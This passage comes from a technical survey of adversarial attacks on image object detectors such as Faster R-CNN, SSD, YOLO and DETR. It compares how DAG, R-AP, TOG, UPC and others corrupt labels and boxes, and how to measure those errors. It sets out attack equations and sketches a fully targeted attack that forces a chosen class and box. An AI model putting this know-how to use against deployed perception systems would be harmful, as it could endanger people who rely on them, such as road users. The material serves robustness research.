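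DAG also sometimes aims to make objects disappear rather than flip their labels. Xie and colleagues assign adversarial labels by permuting the 21 classes of PASCAL VOC, counting background as one of them. In every image, one of the 20 object classes therefore has "background" as its adversarial label.

DAG has no fixed perturbation budget. PGD changes nearly every colour value by the same amount, while DAG keeps the relative sizes of the gradients, so most values change by much less than the maximum of 0.5 per step. DAG took 47 iterations on average with a ZFNet backbone and 41 with VGG-16, which limits the change in any colour value to about 24 and 21 levels, respectively, for an average image. The typical change was far smaller. Xie and colleagues report root-mean-square values equivalent to 0.4 to 0.7 of a colour level per pixel, with the three channels combined.

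### Why DAG needs so many proposals

Faster R-CNN computes its proposals from the image, so a perturbation changes the list of proposals as well as their classes. DAG is designed only to make the detector misclassify a fixed list of proposals taken from the clean image. If that list contains only the usual 300 or so, the perturbed image can produce proposals that aren't on it, and the detector may classify those correctly.

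Xie and colleagues solved this by making the proposals denser. The region proposal network has its own NMS step, which normally deletes proposals that overlap a higher-scoring one by more than 0.70. They raised this limit to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals from around 300 to around 3,000. For boxes 100 pixels wide that differ only by a sideways shift, a limit of 0.70 leaves neighbours about 18 pixels apart, while 0.90 leaves them about 5 pixels apart. A new proposal is therefore likely to lie within a few pixels of one that DAG has already attacked. The two boxes contain nearly the same features, so the new proposal usually gets the wrong class too.

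DAG keeps proposals from the dense list if they have an IoU above 0.1 with a true object and a score above 0.1 for that object's class. These low thresholds probably help, because if DAG attacked only well-placed proposals, a badly placed one could keep the label "dog" and become the final detection. The attack would then displace the box instead of flipping the label as intended.

When Xie and colleagues varied the NMS limit, a denser list of proposals made the attack stronger but required more iterations. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) gives the same reason for extracting proposals densely, although its loss also shifts the proposals' centres and distorts their proportions. SSD doesn't have this problem, because its anchors are the same for every image.

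On the VOC 2007 test set, DAG reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 58.7 to 3.6 with ZFNet and from 69.1 to 5.9 with VGG-16. Versions trained on more data had a higher mAP before the attack but fell further, to 2.0 and 3.4. Shuffling the rows and columns of the perturbation removed almost all of the effect, so the pattern caused the damage, not the amount of noise. These results are from 2017 and use backbones that newer detectors have replaced, so they are weak evidence of how well DAG would work on a current detector.

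Xie and colleagues didn't measure what happened to the boxes. Some probably moved, because Faster R-CNN predicts separate offsets for each class and the perturbation changes the proposals too. Later attacks on labels include the mislabelling mode of TOG (a family of gradient attacks on detectors), as well as CAA and EBAD, which are meant for detectors whose weights the attacker doesn't have.

### Distorting the proposals

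Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, attacked the region proposal network instead of the final classifier. Their method, R-AP, minimises the sum of a "label loss" and a "shape loss":

$$L_{label} = \sum_j z_j \log s_j, \qquad L_{shape} = \sum_j z_j \sum_{m \in \{x,y,w,h\}} (t_{j,m} - \tau_m)^2.$$

Here $s_j$ is the network's confidence that proposal $j$ contains an object, and $t_{j,m}$ are the four offsets predicted for that proposal. The indicator $z_j$ is 1 for proposals with a confidence above 0.4 and an IoU above 0.1 with a true object, and 0 otherwise.

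The label loss acts on the region proposal network, which separates objects from background but does not classify them as, for example, dogs or cats. Minimising this loss makes the detector drop proposals in order to leave objects undetected.

The shape loss pulls all four offsets towards $\tau = 100{,}000$, a value no real box needs. As the offsets grow, the proposal moves right and down and becomes wider and taller. The proposal should then fit badly even when the detector still recognises an object.

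Each iteration scales the summed gradient to a fixed length, subtracts it from the image and clips the result to the range from 0 to 255. The attack stops after 210 iterations, or earlier if no positive proposals remain or the image's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) falls below 30 dB, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 8 brightness levels.

As R-AP's equations are written, the shape loss should determine almost all of the perturbation. Its slope with respect to each offset is about 200,000 in size, while the slope of the label loss with respect to a proposal's logit is $1 - s_j$, which is below 0.6 for every proposal that counts. Unless the code weights the terms in a way the equations leave out, R-AP is very nearly an attack on the box alone. Li and colleagues also report that all runs lasted the full 210 iterations. A run would have ended early if no positive proposals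 had been left, so some confident proposals survived in every image, as one would expect if the label loss had little effect.

The paper tests both losses together on 3,000 random images from COCO's 2014 validation set. It doesn't test each loss separately, so its results don't show the effect of either one alone. In the table, the attacker has access to the weights of the region proposal network.

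| Faster R-CNN backbone | mAP at IoU 0.5, before → after | mAP at IoU 0.7, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 59.2 → 5.1 | 47.3 → 3.1 |
| MobileNet (first version) | 47.1 → 11.0 | 32.6 → 6.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 59.5 → 10.5 | 49.4 → 6.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 63.5 → 16.8 | 53.6 → 11.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 64.8 → 17.3 | 54.5 → 10.6 |

Random noise lowered the scores by at most about one point. The MobileNet here is the predecessor of MobileNetV2, so its result doesn't apply directly to MobileNetV2.

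The boxes that remain after the R-AP attack seem to fit worse. Before the attack, the score at an IoU threshold of 0.7 was between 69% and 84% of the score at 0.5. After it, the share was only 55% to 65%. If R-AP had only deleted objects at random and left the other boxes alone, the share should have stayed about the same. However, a change in class scores that made NMS choose worse boxes could produce the same pattern.

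The example images contain both kinds of error. In one, a detector with ResNet-50 misses a person. In another, the detector identifies the object correctly but gives it a badly shaped box. These examples use a sum of perturbations from all five networks, so they don't isolate the shape loss either.

R-AP also does not attack the second stage of Faster R-CNN, which may correct a box that the attack has moved only a little, so shifting a proposal does not necessarily shift the final detection.

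### Minimising the overlap itself

An attack can also lower the IoU between the predicted box and the true box directly, without targeting the offsets. *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) includes this "bounding box shift" as one of three tasks, along with making an object vanish and giving it a wrong label.

Adversarial Semantic Contours (ASC) differs from the other attacks in which pixels it may change. In COCO images, it alters at most 5% of the object's area, but it has no tight limit on how much each pixel changes, so the changes can be visible. It takes the object's outline from a segmentation of the image and optimises the colours along the outline with gradient steps similar to PGD. If that fails, a stronger version also samples pixels near the outline. The results don't show what a faint perturbation of the whole image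 would do.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 1,000 people from COCO. They measured box shift with Complete IoU (CIoU), which is IoU minus penalties for the distance between the box centres and for different proportions. The table shows four of the detectors after the stronger version of the attack. Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN to also outline objects, and Swin-T is a transformer backbone.

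| Detector | People still detected after vanishing attack | People still detected as people after mislabelling attack | Mean CIoU, before → after box-shift attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD512 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.84 → 0.01 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.87 → 0.05 |
| Mask R-CNN with Swin-T | 10.7% | 3.9% | 0.91 → 0.13 |
| DETR | 5.2% | 4.9% | 0.94 → 0.11 |

The last column is weaker evidence of box displacement than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues count a missing prediction as a CIoU of 0, the same as a box that is completely off. The mean of 0.05 on Faster R-CNN could occur if nearly every person still had a box but it was almost completely off, or if 94% of the people had no box and the other 6% kept their original boxes.

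The other two tasks have the same problem. In the vanishing task, a person counts as detected only if a sufficiently confident box has an IoU above 0.5, so a person whose box has been displaced counts as vanished. The mislabelling task also requires the correct class, so a person who has vanished, or whose box has moved, counts as mislabelled. All three attacks work by their own measures, but the results aren't evidence that they produce three different errors.

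An attack that optimises only the box may also fail to move it far enough to cause an error. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), which studies visible patches in driving scenes, reports that optimising only the IoU can lower it to around 0.6 while the confidence stays high enough for the object to remain detectable. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, such a box still counts as correct. Faint perturbations differ from patches, but box-only attacks that use them may have the same problem.

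### Promoting a box that is already wrong

ShiftAttack (H. Li et al., 2024) causes the same error in a different way. A detector makes many predictions for each object, and some of them already fit badly. ShiftAttack promotes these low-IoU predictions to replace the better ones, so it doesn't need to compute a new wrong position.

An attack that promotes a bad box relies on non-maximum suppression (NMS) to remove the good one. The attack in *Daedalus* (2019) instead aims to disable NMS. It raises the confidence of many boxes, shrinks them and spreads them apart so that they no longer overlap enough for NMS to delete them, which leaves the image full of redundant detections.

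Whether promoting a worse box makes the detection incorrect depends on the NMS threshold. At SSD's threshold of 0.45, the promoted box can delete the best one and still have an IoU below the required 0.5 with the dog. At 0.65, the YOLO default, a promoted box can delete a box that fits the dog exactly only if their IoU exceeds 0.65. The promoted box's IoU with the dog then also exceeds 0.65, so the detection still counts as correct.

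To displace the box in that case, the attacker must also push the exact box below the confidence threshold, so that the detector discards it without NMS. The same is true of DETR, which has no NMS. The detector may report both boxes if the attacker only promotes the bad one, and the object disappears if the attacker only suppresses the exact one and no other box is confident enough.

The 2025 patch study describes the same replacement of good boxes with worse ones as a side effect of attacks on confidence. This replacement reduces mAP without hiding the object, and ShiftAttack is designed to cause it.

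A success measure for attacks on the box alone has to distinguish a moved box from a missing one. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021), another study of patches, counts a localisation attack as successful if no predicted box of the correct class has an IoU of 50% or more with the object. Its example shows seven attacks on one image of a person, whose box has an IoU of 95% before the attack. Five leave a "person" box with an IoU between 44% and 50%, and the other two hide the person from the detector. If a missing box counts as no overlap, all seven succeed by this measure, as would an attack that changed only the label.

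The five boxes that moved ended up only just below the threshold. If a box shifts purely sideways and keeps its size, an IoU of 44% corresponds to a move of about 39% of its width, and an IoU of 50% to a move of one third. Under a stricter definition of displacement, such as an IoU below 0.3, none of the seven would have had a displaced box.

### Changing pixels away from the object

All the attacks so far are allowed to change pixels on the object itself. The large receptive fields of detectors suggest that this isn't necessary. *Butterfly Effect Attack* (Doan, Yüksel and Cheng, 2022) tested this by changing only the right half of an image and looking for errors in the left half.

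They didn't use gradients. Instead, they ran a genetic algorithm that starts with 101 candidate perturbations, most of them random noise, and improves them over 100 rounds by combining and mutating them. It looks for perturbations that are small, lie far from the detected objects and do much damage. For the original boxes $\mathcal{B}$ and the new boxes $\mathcal{B}'$, the algorithm measures damage with

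$$D = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|} \sum_{B \in \mathcal{B}} \ \max_{\substack{B' \in \mathcal{B}' \\ \text{same class}}} \text{IoU}(B, B').$$

$D$ is 1 if nothing changes. A box that moves or changes size lowers $D$ slightly, and an object that disappears or changes class contributes 0.

The experiments tested 25 YOLOv5 and 25 DETR models, trained with different random seeds, on 16 KITTI images each. On the untouched side, boxes changed size, objects disappeared, and new objects appeared where there were none. Some errors also went away, when the detector found an object it had missed before or stopped reporting one that didn't exist. Doan and colleagues don't list a change of class among the observed effects, although it would have raised the score on their damage measure.

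DETR was more vulnerable than YOLOv5. In one image, a small perturbation on the right shrank DETR's box around a car on the left, while much stronger, clearly visible noise did not change YOLOv5's detections on that side. Doan and colleagues suspect that the cause is DETR's attention mechanism, which connects any two regions of an image. This explanation fits measurements that Zhang and colleagues made for ASC. They perturbed small areas one at a time and compared how much each contributed to an attack. Areas outside the object contributed about a third as much as areas inside it for SSD, and nearly four fifths as much for DETR.

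How often each error occurs remains unclear. Small perturbations reached a $D$ of about 0.6, but different errors can produce that value. With ten objects in an image, all ten boxes could have shrunk to an IoU of 0.6, or four objects could have disappeared while six stayed the same. $D$ also uses the detector's own earlier output as its reference, so correcting a bad box counts as damage.

Changing pixels outside the box can change labels too. In an example from *Out-of-the-box* (2025), YOLO first detects a car. After one change to pixels outside the car's box, it reports a truck with a confidence of 0.38 and still reports the car with 0.26, so a confidence threshold of 0.3 would leave only the wrong label. After another change, it reports a bench with 0.40.

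### When "attacking bounding boxes" means removing them

*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) uses boxes mainly to determine where the perturbation goes, although it sounds like an attack on box positions. The attack changes only pixels inside the boxes that the detector currently predicts, and it continues until no boxes are left.

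At each iteration it updates the image as

$$x^{(i+1)} = x^{(i)} + \lambda \, \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \odot M,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the sum of the localisation, objectness and classification losses, $\lambda$ is the step size, and $M$ is a mask that is zero outside the predicted boxes. The detector then runs again on the new image, and the attack updates the mask. It can stop early if the perturbed image differs too much from the original or if the attack has reached a chosen success rate. This control over the difference is what "distortion-aware" refers to.

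The summed loss includes the localisation loss, so the attack does influence box positions. But Pham and colleagues describe the method as perturbing confidence scores, and the stopping rule depends only on whether detections disappear. If a box moves far from its object but the detector still reports it, the attack continues. The paper doesn't measure how far any box moved.

On COCO's 2017 validation set, with a confidence threshold of 0.5 and the attacker holding the weights, the attack reduced the mAP of YOLOv8n from 25.0 to 0.06, that of Faster R-CNN from 27.9 to 0.1 and that of RetinaNet, another one-stage detector, from 22.9 to 0.3. Several of the paper's "success attack rates" are the relative fall in mAP. For example, when the mAP of YOLOv8s drops from 33.26 to 2.93, the paper calls this a success rate of 91.19%. This rate doesn't measure how many objects disappeared or how many boxes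 moved.

The attack also causes other errors before it removes detections. In one example with separate objects, the detector first detects the wrong objects and then, by the 90th iteration, detects nothing at a confidence threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.25, it still detects objects, but inaccurately from the 75th iteration onwards. When one object's box lies inside another's, the attack needs about 580 iterations to remove all detections at the 0.5 threshold.

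The survey by Nguyen and colleagues also confuses moving boxes with removing them, listing an attack that shrinks bounding boxes under "object vanishing". A shrunken box and a missing box may both count as a failure to find the object, but they are different errors, because a self-driving car that receives a box half the right size still has evidence that something is there.

### What each attack targets

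| Attack | Loss term attacked | Intended error | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | Class logits of a dense set of proposals | Label flip | One class per image is pushed towards background; effect on boxes unmeasured |
| R-AP | Object confidence and box offsets of proposals | Disappearance and box displacement | mAP combines the two; examples show both |
| ASC, box-shift task | IoU with the true box | Box displacement | Objects may vanish, which counts as a shift |
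| ShiftAttack | Ranking of existing predictions, in favour of those with low IoU | Box displacement | Without enough overlap for NMS, the good box can remain |
| Butterfly Effect Attack | Same-class IoU with the original boxes (no gradient) | Any error far from the changed pixels | Some existing errors disappear |
| Distortion-aware attack | Total detection loss, inside the predicted boxes only | Disappearance | Wrong detections along the way; box displacement unmeasured |

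## Which attacks damage both, and can the attacker choose the new label and box?

Raising the whole detection loss can make both labels and boxes wrong, but it doesn't control which error each object gets. An attacker who wants both errors on one object needs an objective for that object. To also choose the new label and box, the attacker has to add a target for each. For a dog with true box $B$ and an IoU threshold of 0.5, these aims have different conditions for success.

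| Aim | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Higher total loss | the detection loss exceeds its value on the clean image |
| Joint error | the detector reports the dog with a wrong class in a box whose IoU with $B$ is below 0.5, and no correct detection remains |
| Fully targeted error | the detector reports the chosen class $c^*$ in a box close to the chosen box $b^*$, and no correct detection remains |

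The loss can easily rise without a joint error. In SSD, for example, the classification loss also rises if the dog's anchors switch to "background", and the detector then reports no box for the dog.

### The modes of TOG

TOG, short for Targeted adversarial Objectness Gradient, is a family of attacks that share one update rule. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, change the image until the detector's output matches a list of detections that the attacker has written:

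$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(i)} - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}^*(x^{(i)}, O^*)\big)\Big).$$

This is PGD with a list $O^*$ in place of a single label. Each entry has a class and a box, and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is all or part of the detection loss. Chow and colleagues took ten steps of about 2 colour levels each and limited the total change to 8 levels.

The same group added an untargeted mode in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020). The table gives that paper's four modes without the projection that ends every step. $O$ is the list of true objects and $\varnothing$ is an empty list.

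| Mode | Update | Terms it attacks | What it should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | $x + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, O)$ | Objectness, box and class | Nothing |
| Vanishing | $x - \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{obj}(x, \varnothing)$ | Objectness | Nothing |
| Fabrication | $x + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{obj}(x, \varnothing)$ | Objectness | Nothing |
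| Mislabelling | $x - \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, O^*)$, where $O^*$ has the old boxes and new labels | Class | Objectness and boxes |

Vanishing and fabrication attacks use the same loss and differ only in the sign of the update. If the list of objects is empty, every candidate box should have an objectness $C_i$ of 0, and in YOLOv3 the loss is $-\sum_i \log(1 - C_i)$. The vanishing attack lowers this loss, pushing all the scores towards 0 so that objects disappear, while the fabrication attack raises it, pushing the scores towards 1 so that the detector reports objects where there are none. Neither update includes a class or box term, so the attacker doesn't control what the false objects are or where they appear.

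The mislabelling mode uses the full loss, but its box term keeps the boxes in place. That term is the squared difference between the predicted box and the box in the list. If the boxes in the list come from the detector's output on the clean image, as in *TOG*, the term and its gradient start at or near zero. If a box then drifts, the term pulls it back.

In this mode, the attacker can choose any new labels. Chow and colleagues tested two targets for each object, the class with the second-highest score and the class with the lowest. In one example, SSD detects a person on a bicycle. It reports a dog and a horse when the attack targets the second-highest classes, and two buses when it targets the lowest. The attacker can also relabel only some objects. In another example, the detector labels a stop sign as an umbrella but still detects a car correctly.

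Chow and colleagues count a mislabelling attack as successful only if the object gets the chosen label and its box still overlaps the old one sufficiently. An attack that also changed the box too much would therefore count as a failure. Of the four modes, mislabelling gives the attacker the most control, but only over the label.

Only the untargeted mode attacks every part of the detector's output. It cut the mAP of five detectors on PASCAL VOC to below 3, but its effect varies from image to image. On four example images, Faster R-CNN reported only false objects in three and nothing in the fourth, which showed two cats.

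The two papers name the modes inconsistently. In *TOG*, fabrication means raising the full loss on the detector's own clean detections, which is almost the rule that the later paper calls untargeted, so the two papers' fabrication results are not comparable. Their formulas for vanishing are equivalent, although they look different because *TOG* uses the full loss. With an empty list, the class and box terms have no objects to sum over, and taking the sign removes the constant weight on what remains.

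*TOG* also includes a universal version, a single perturbation that works on any image. Chow and colleagues computed it from 12,800 training images to make objects vanish, so the attacker can't use it to choose new labels or boxes either.

### Forcing both errors on one object

An attack can damage both labels and boxes by corrupting the features they share. Chow and colleagues describe such a method, Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA), which trains a generator network to push the backbone's feature maps towards random maps fixed in advance. It combines this with DAG's loss on class scores. The detection head then computes labels and boxes from the damaged features, but the objective specifies neither the new label nor the new box. In the comparison on Faster R-CNN, UEA lowered mAP from 67.4 to 18.1, and several of its example images show missed objects. Its perturbations were large, changing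 some colour values by up to about 87 levels.

The physical attack in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, known as UPC, has an explicit pair of losses for the class and the box. It attacks Faster R-CNN by minimising

$$L_{cls} = \mathbb{E}_{p \in \hat{P}}\big[C_y(p)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{p \in P^*}\big[\text{CE}(C(p), y')\big], \qquad L_{reg} = \sum_{p \in P^*} \big\| R_y(p) - \Delta d \big\|_2.$$

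$C_y(p)$ is the score of the true class $y$ for proposal $p$, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the detector is confident of the attacker's class $y'$. $R_y(p)$ are the box offsets for class $y$, and $\Delta d$ is a fixed set of incorrect offsets. $\hat{P}$ contains the top-scoring proposals, and $P^*$ contains those the detector classifies as $y$. Minimising both losses lowers the score of the true class, raises the score of the attacker's class and distorts the boxes.

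UPC attacks only the region proposal network for the first 100 iterations, to reduce the number of good proposals, and then adds these two losses. It produces a pattern for clothing or a mask, computed from 200 pictures of people with simulated lighting and folds. The pattern has to resemble a natural image but doesn't have to match the clothes it covers, so it is plainly visible. UPC shows how to write the two losses, but its results aren't evidence of what a faint perturbation can do.

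The pair also has a weakness when the attacker wants both the label and the box to be wrong. $L_{reg}$ distorts the offsets for the true class, but Faster R-CNN no longer uses those offsets once the label flips. To displace the reported box, the attacker should use $R_{y'}$ in place of $R_y$.

A joint error also requires the detector to stay confident, because an object with no box has no label or position to get wrong. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, use a loss that addresses this. They study backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone implants during training and later activates with a trigger pattern, and they repair such detectors with the help of adversarial examples. To produce a wrong label, they minimise

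$$L_{wrong} = \log\big(1 + e^{\,\tau - s_{oth}}\big),$$

where $s_{oth}$ is the highest score of any wrong class and $\tau$ is the confidence threshold. This pushes a wrong class towards the threshold instead of merely lowering the right one. A further term concentrates the wrong scores on a single class, since several weak wrong labels could all stay below the threshold.

Many detectors score each class independently, so a high score for "cat" doesn't imply a low one for "dog". Dunnett and colleagues note that one well-known backdoor attack often leaves the original label in place next to the new one. An objective for joint errors would therefore need to raise a wrong class's score above the threshold, push the true class's score below it, and increase the localisation error, all within the predictions for the same object. These requirements follow from the definition of a joint error, but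 neither UPC nor the backdoor study tests them.

### Choosing the new label and the new box

TOG's update rule allows a fully targeted attack. The attacker would write the chosen class $c^*$ and the chosen box $b^*$ into the list $O^*$, then perturb the image to lower the detection loss for that list. None of TOG's modes does this, because the mislabelling mode keeps the old boxes and the other modes have no target box.

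For SSD, the first step is to invert the box formula, which gives the offsets that would turn an anchor $d$ into $b^*$:

$$t^*_x = \frac{b^*_{cx} - d_{cx}}{d_w},\quad t^*_y = \frac{b^*_{cy} - d_{cy}}{d_h},\quad t^*_w = \ln\frac{b^*_w}{d_w},\quad t^*_h = \ln\frac{b^*_h}{d_h}.$$

The attacker then solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \sum_{j \in A_{new}} \Big[ -\log p_{j,c^*} + \lambda \sum_m s\big(t_{j,m} - t^*_{j,m}\big) \Big] \;+\; \mu \sum_{j \in A_{old}} -\log p_{j,bg}.$$

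$A_{new}$ contains the anchors that match $b^*$, and $A_{old}$ contains the dog's remaining anchors. The first sum makes the new anchors predict the chosen class and box, using the same smooth L1 function $s$ as in training. The last sum turns the old anchors into background. The weights are $\lambda$ and $\mu$.

The difficulty of forcing a chosen label and box depends largely on the distance between the original box and the target box $b^*$. Suppose the dog's box is 100 pixels square and the anchors of that size are 16 pixels apart. In the dog's own row, the anchors centred at −32, −16, 0, 16 and 32 pixels from its centre match its box because their IoU with it is above 0.5. If $b^*$ has the same size and lies 40 pixels to the right, it matches the anchors at 16, 32, 48 and 64. The attack must then change the label and offsets predicted at 16 and 32, which match both boxes, create detections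 at 48 and 64, and suppress those at −32, −16 and 0.

The attack must therefore suppress the anchor that fits the dog best, along with others. This will usually be the case, because SSD matches anchors at an IoU of 0.5, the same threshold that defines a displaced box here. An anchor that fits the dog exactly has an IoU below 0.5 with any displaced target box.

At a distance of 200 pixels, the two boxes have no anchors in common, so a single perturbation, within a single budget, has to suppress the dog in one place and fabricate a cat in another. If only the fabrication works, the detector reports both animals, because SSD's NMS doesn't compare boxes of different classes; if only the suppression works, it reports neither. Even if both work, TIDE would record a missed object and a fabricated one rather than a joint error.

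An attacker who reuses SSD's training code doesn't have to implement all of the suppression, because the code already treats every anchor that doesn't match $b^*$ as background. An anchor that still has a high "dog" score has a very high loss as background, so it is likely to be among the background anchors that the code keeps.

Other detectors add their own difficulties. Faster R-CNN needs a region proposal near $b^*$ before its second stage can classify anything there. Detectors of the DETR family match predictions to objects by class score as well as position, so the match can change whenever the attack changes a score. Dunnett and colleagues found that successive gradient steps on DINO, a successor of DETR, could therefore act on different predictions. Using all predictions with an IoU above 0.5 with the object instead improved their repaired detectors. This wouldn't suit an attack that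 moves the box, because a box that moves far enough drops out of the set. Choosing the predictions once, on the clean image, would avoid both problems.

A test for a successful attack should require the predicted box to overlap the target $b^*$ and to have an IoU below 0.5 with the true box. Suppose $b^*$ lies 40 pixels to the right of the dog's true box. A predicted box that has moved only 7 pixels to the right already has an IoU of 0.50 with $b^*$, so a test that checks only overlap with the target would count it as a success, even though its IoU with the true box is still 0.87. With the second requirement, the box in this example would have to move at least 34 pixels.

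Published attacks cover parts of the problem. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes a "creation attack" that makes YOLOv2 report a new object. The attack raises a box's confidence to 0.2 before increasing the probability of the chosen class. This order makes sense because a class label has no effect if the detector discards the box.

The closest attack with a faint perturbation is in *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022). They write that existing targeted attacks only relabel objects the detector has already found. Their method adds an object of a chosen class to any image. To add a cat, for example, it changes the image until its internal features resemble those of a cat in a second picture. One set of weights marks the feature channels that matter for the class "cat", and another marks the places where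 the second picture's features are active.

The experiments covered 1,000 COCO images, with eight target classes each. With a budget of 16, the chosen object appeared in 99.8% of attacks on YOLOv5 and 42.1% of those on Faster R-CNN. With a budget of 8, the rates were 96.1% and 8.0%. These rates count any detection of the chosen class, wherever its box is. The attack matches features to those of a second picture, location by location, so the attacker could probably choose the position by moving the object in that picture, but the experiments don't measure this. The method doesn't remove the original objects.

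Zhang, Sun and colleagues changed TOG to raise objectness and the chosen class score together, and it succeeded in 17.2% of attacks on Faster R-CNN but only 0.2% on YOLOv5. They suspect that the two goals require conflicting pixel changes in YOLOv5, which computes both scores in the same layer. If so, adding a target box could worsen the conflict. But CAA, a later attack based on TOG, reached 26.9% on YOLOv5 after the same change, so a conflict between the two scores can't fully explain TOG's low success rate there.

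No published paper seems to report how often an attack achieves both a chosen label and a chosen box on the same object, though one may exist, especially for patch attacks. For example, Chow and colleagues describe DPatch as making detectors find objects either at random positions or where the patch lies, which gives the attacker some control over position. For perturbations spread over the whole image, the fully targeted attack is a clear goal, but its success rate has not been measured.

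### Does attacking the box make the attack stronger?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether an attack should also target the box. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* that it should. They write that if an attack lowers only the confidence, accurate box regression can help the detector recover the detection. Their patch, TriPatch, therefore combines losses on confidence, the box and NMS.

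To test this, they removed each loss in turn and attacked YOLOv5 on INRIA, a dataset of pedestrians. The attack became weaker every time. This supports using all three losses together, but it doesn't show that moving the boxes is what helps. The box loss averages

$$\text{IoU}(B_n, B^*_m) \cdot c_n$$

over predicted boxes $B_n$ with confidence $c_n$ and true boxes $B^*_m$. A box with an IoU of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.8 contributes 0.72. The attack can halve that by lowering the confidence to 0.4, without moving the box at all. Removing the box loss therefore also removes some of the pressure on confidence. The NMS loss has the same problem, because it multiplies the overlap of two boxes by both their confidences.

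Under the proposed mechanism, accurate regression can keep a person detected only if the attack leaves at least one box above the confidence threshold, because NMS can only delete boxes.

In the same study, however, UPC, which has paired losses for class and box, was weaker than AdvPatch, which only minimises confidence. Yan and colleagues tested older patches on eight detectors, counting the clean detections as an mAP of 100. UPC left an mAP between 49 and 64, while AdvPatch left between 6 and 39. UPC's patterns must also look natural, which probably accounts for much of the gap. TriPatch was the strongest, leaving 1 to 28.

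Dunnett and colleagues argue that raising the full detection loss disturbs localisation unnecessarily when the attacker only wants to change the label or make the object disappear. They recommend raising only the classification loss, and only for predictions that match the chosen object. They keep the perturbation inside that object's box and compute it in 30 steps with a budget of 8.

Their ablation compares the full loss with the classification loss alone on YOLOv5, DINO and the anchor-free one-stage detector FCOS. The classification loss alone gave a measurable improvement against backdoors that change labels and a marginal one against backdoors that hide objects. They describe the two losses as equivalent in most cases. In YOLOv5 and FCOS, the classification term made up most of the full loss, so dropping the box term changed little. In DINO, the two terms contributed more equally.

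The ablation is indirect evidence about attacks, because Dunnett and colleagues measured how well the adversarial examples helped to repair a detector rather than how far the boxes moved. The full loss plausibly disturbs localisation, since it contains a term that rewards doing so, but the ablation doesn't show by how much.

The two recommendations are compatible because they serve different aims. Yan and colleagues want a person to go undetected, so any damage to confidence or position helps them. Dunnett and colleagues want errors like those of a backdoor, which doesn't change the box. An attacker who wants to change both the label and the box can't use either objective unchanged, because the attack needs the localisation term that Dunnett and colleagues leave out and must preserve the confidence that TriPatch suppresses.

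## How can label errors and box errors be measured separately?

Measuring label errors and box errors separately requires checking the class and the overlap of each detection independently, and counting objects that fail both checks as a separate group. Most published measures merge the two checks into one number. Which error matters more depends on the use. Bolya and colleagues point out that a tumour detector mainly has to recognise that a tumour is there, because someone can correct the position by hand, whereas a robot that grasps objects needs an accurate position.

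### What a fall in mAP hides

Wrong labels and displaced boxes lower mAP in the same way, and missing or invented objects lower it too, so quite different mixtures of errors can produce the same score. mAP also depends on how detections are ranked by confidence, so an attack can lower it just by raising the confidence of boxes that were already wrong.

In a test without any attack, Bolya and colleagues compared Mask R-CNN with a variant that adjusts the confidence of each object outline according to how well it fits. The average precision of the outlines rose by only 0.2 points, from 58.1 to 58.3. But the average precision lost to badly placed outlines fell by 1.5 points, while the losses from wrong classes, background detections and missed objects grew.

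Averaging mAP over ten IoU thresholds, as COCO does, gives box errors more weight than using a threshold of 0.5 alone. Suppose every object is 100 pixels square, a detector finds them all perfectly, and an attack then shifts every box 20 pixels sideways. The IoU drops to 0.67. mAP at a threshold of 0.5 stays at 100, but the COCO average falls to 40 because only four of its ten thresholds are below 0.67. Bolya and colleagues found the same effect in real detections from Mask R-CNN. When they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the mAP lost to localisation errors grew from 6.2 to 55.1 points, while the mAP lost to wrong classes shrank from 3.3 to 0.2.

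### Success rates that count different things

A success rate can be more specific than mAP, but researchers usually define success to suit their own attack.

Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, introduced EBAD, an attack that uses several surrogate models to give an object a chosen label. In each of 500 images, they picked one object that the target model had detected and chose a class that it had not detected in the image. The attack succeeds if the model then reports the chosen class in a box whose IoU with the object is above 0.3. Choosing an absent class prevents an existing object from counting as a success. But the original label may remain next to the new one, and the new box may have moved far from the object's position. For example, a 100-pixel-wide box shifted 50 pixels sideways has an IoU of 0.33, so EBAD's rule counts it as only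 a label change, although it would be a joint error at a threshold of 0.5.

For Adversarial Semantic Contours (ASC), Zhang and colleagues used an IoU threshold of 0.5 and a confidence threshold that depends on the detector. An earlier paper on the same method, *Adversarial Semantic Contour for Object Detection* (2021), used a confidence threshold of 0.5 throughout.

Under ShiftAttack's narrower rule, an object counts as successfully attacked if it has no correct detection left but does have a false positive of the same class with "a valid IoU". Winter and colleagues don't say which IoU values are valid. Requiring a box of the same class distinguishes moved boxes from missing ones.

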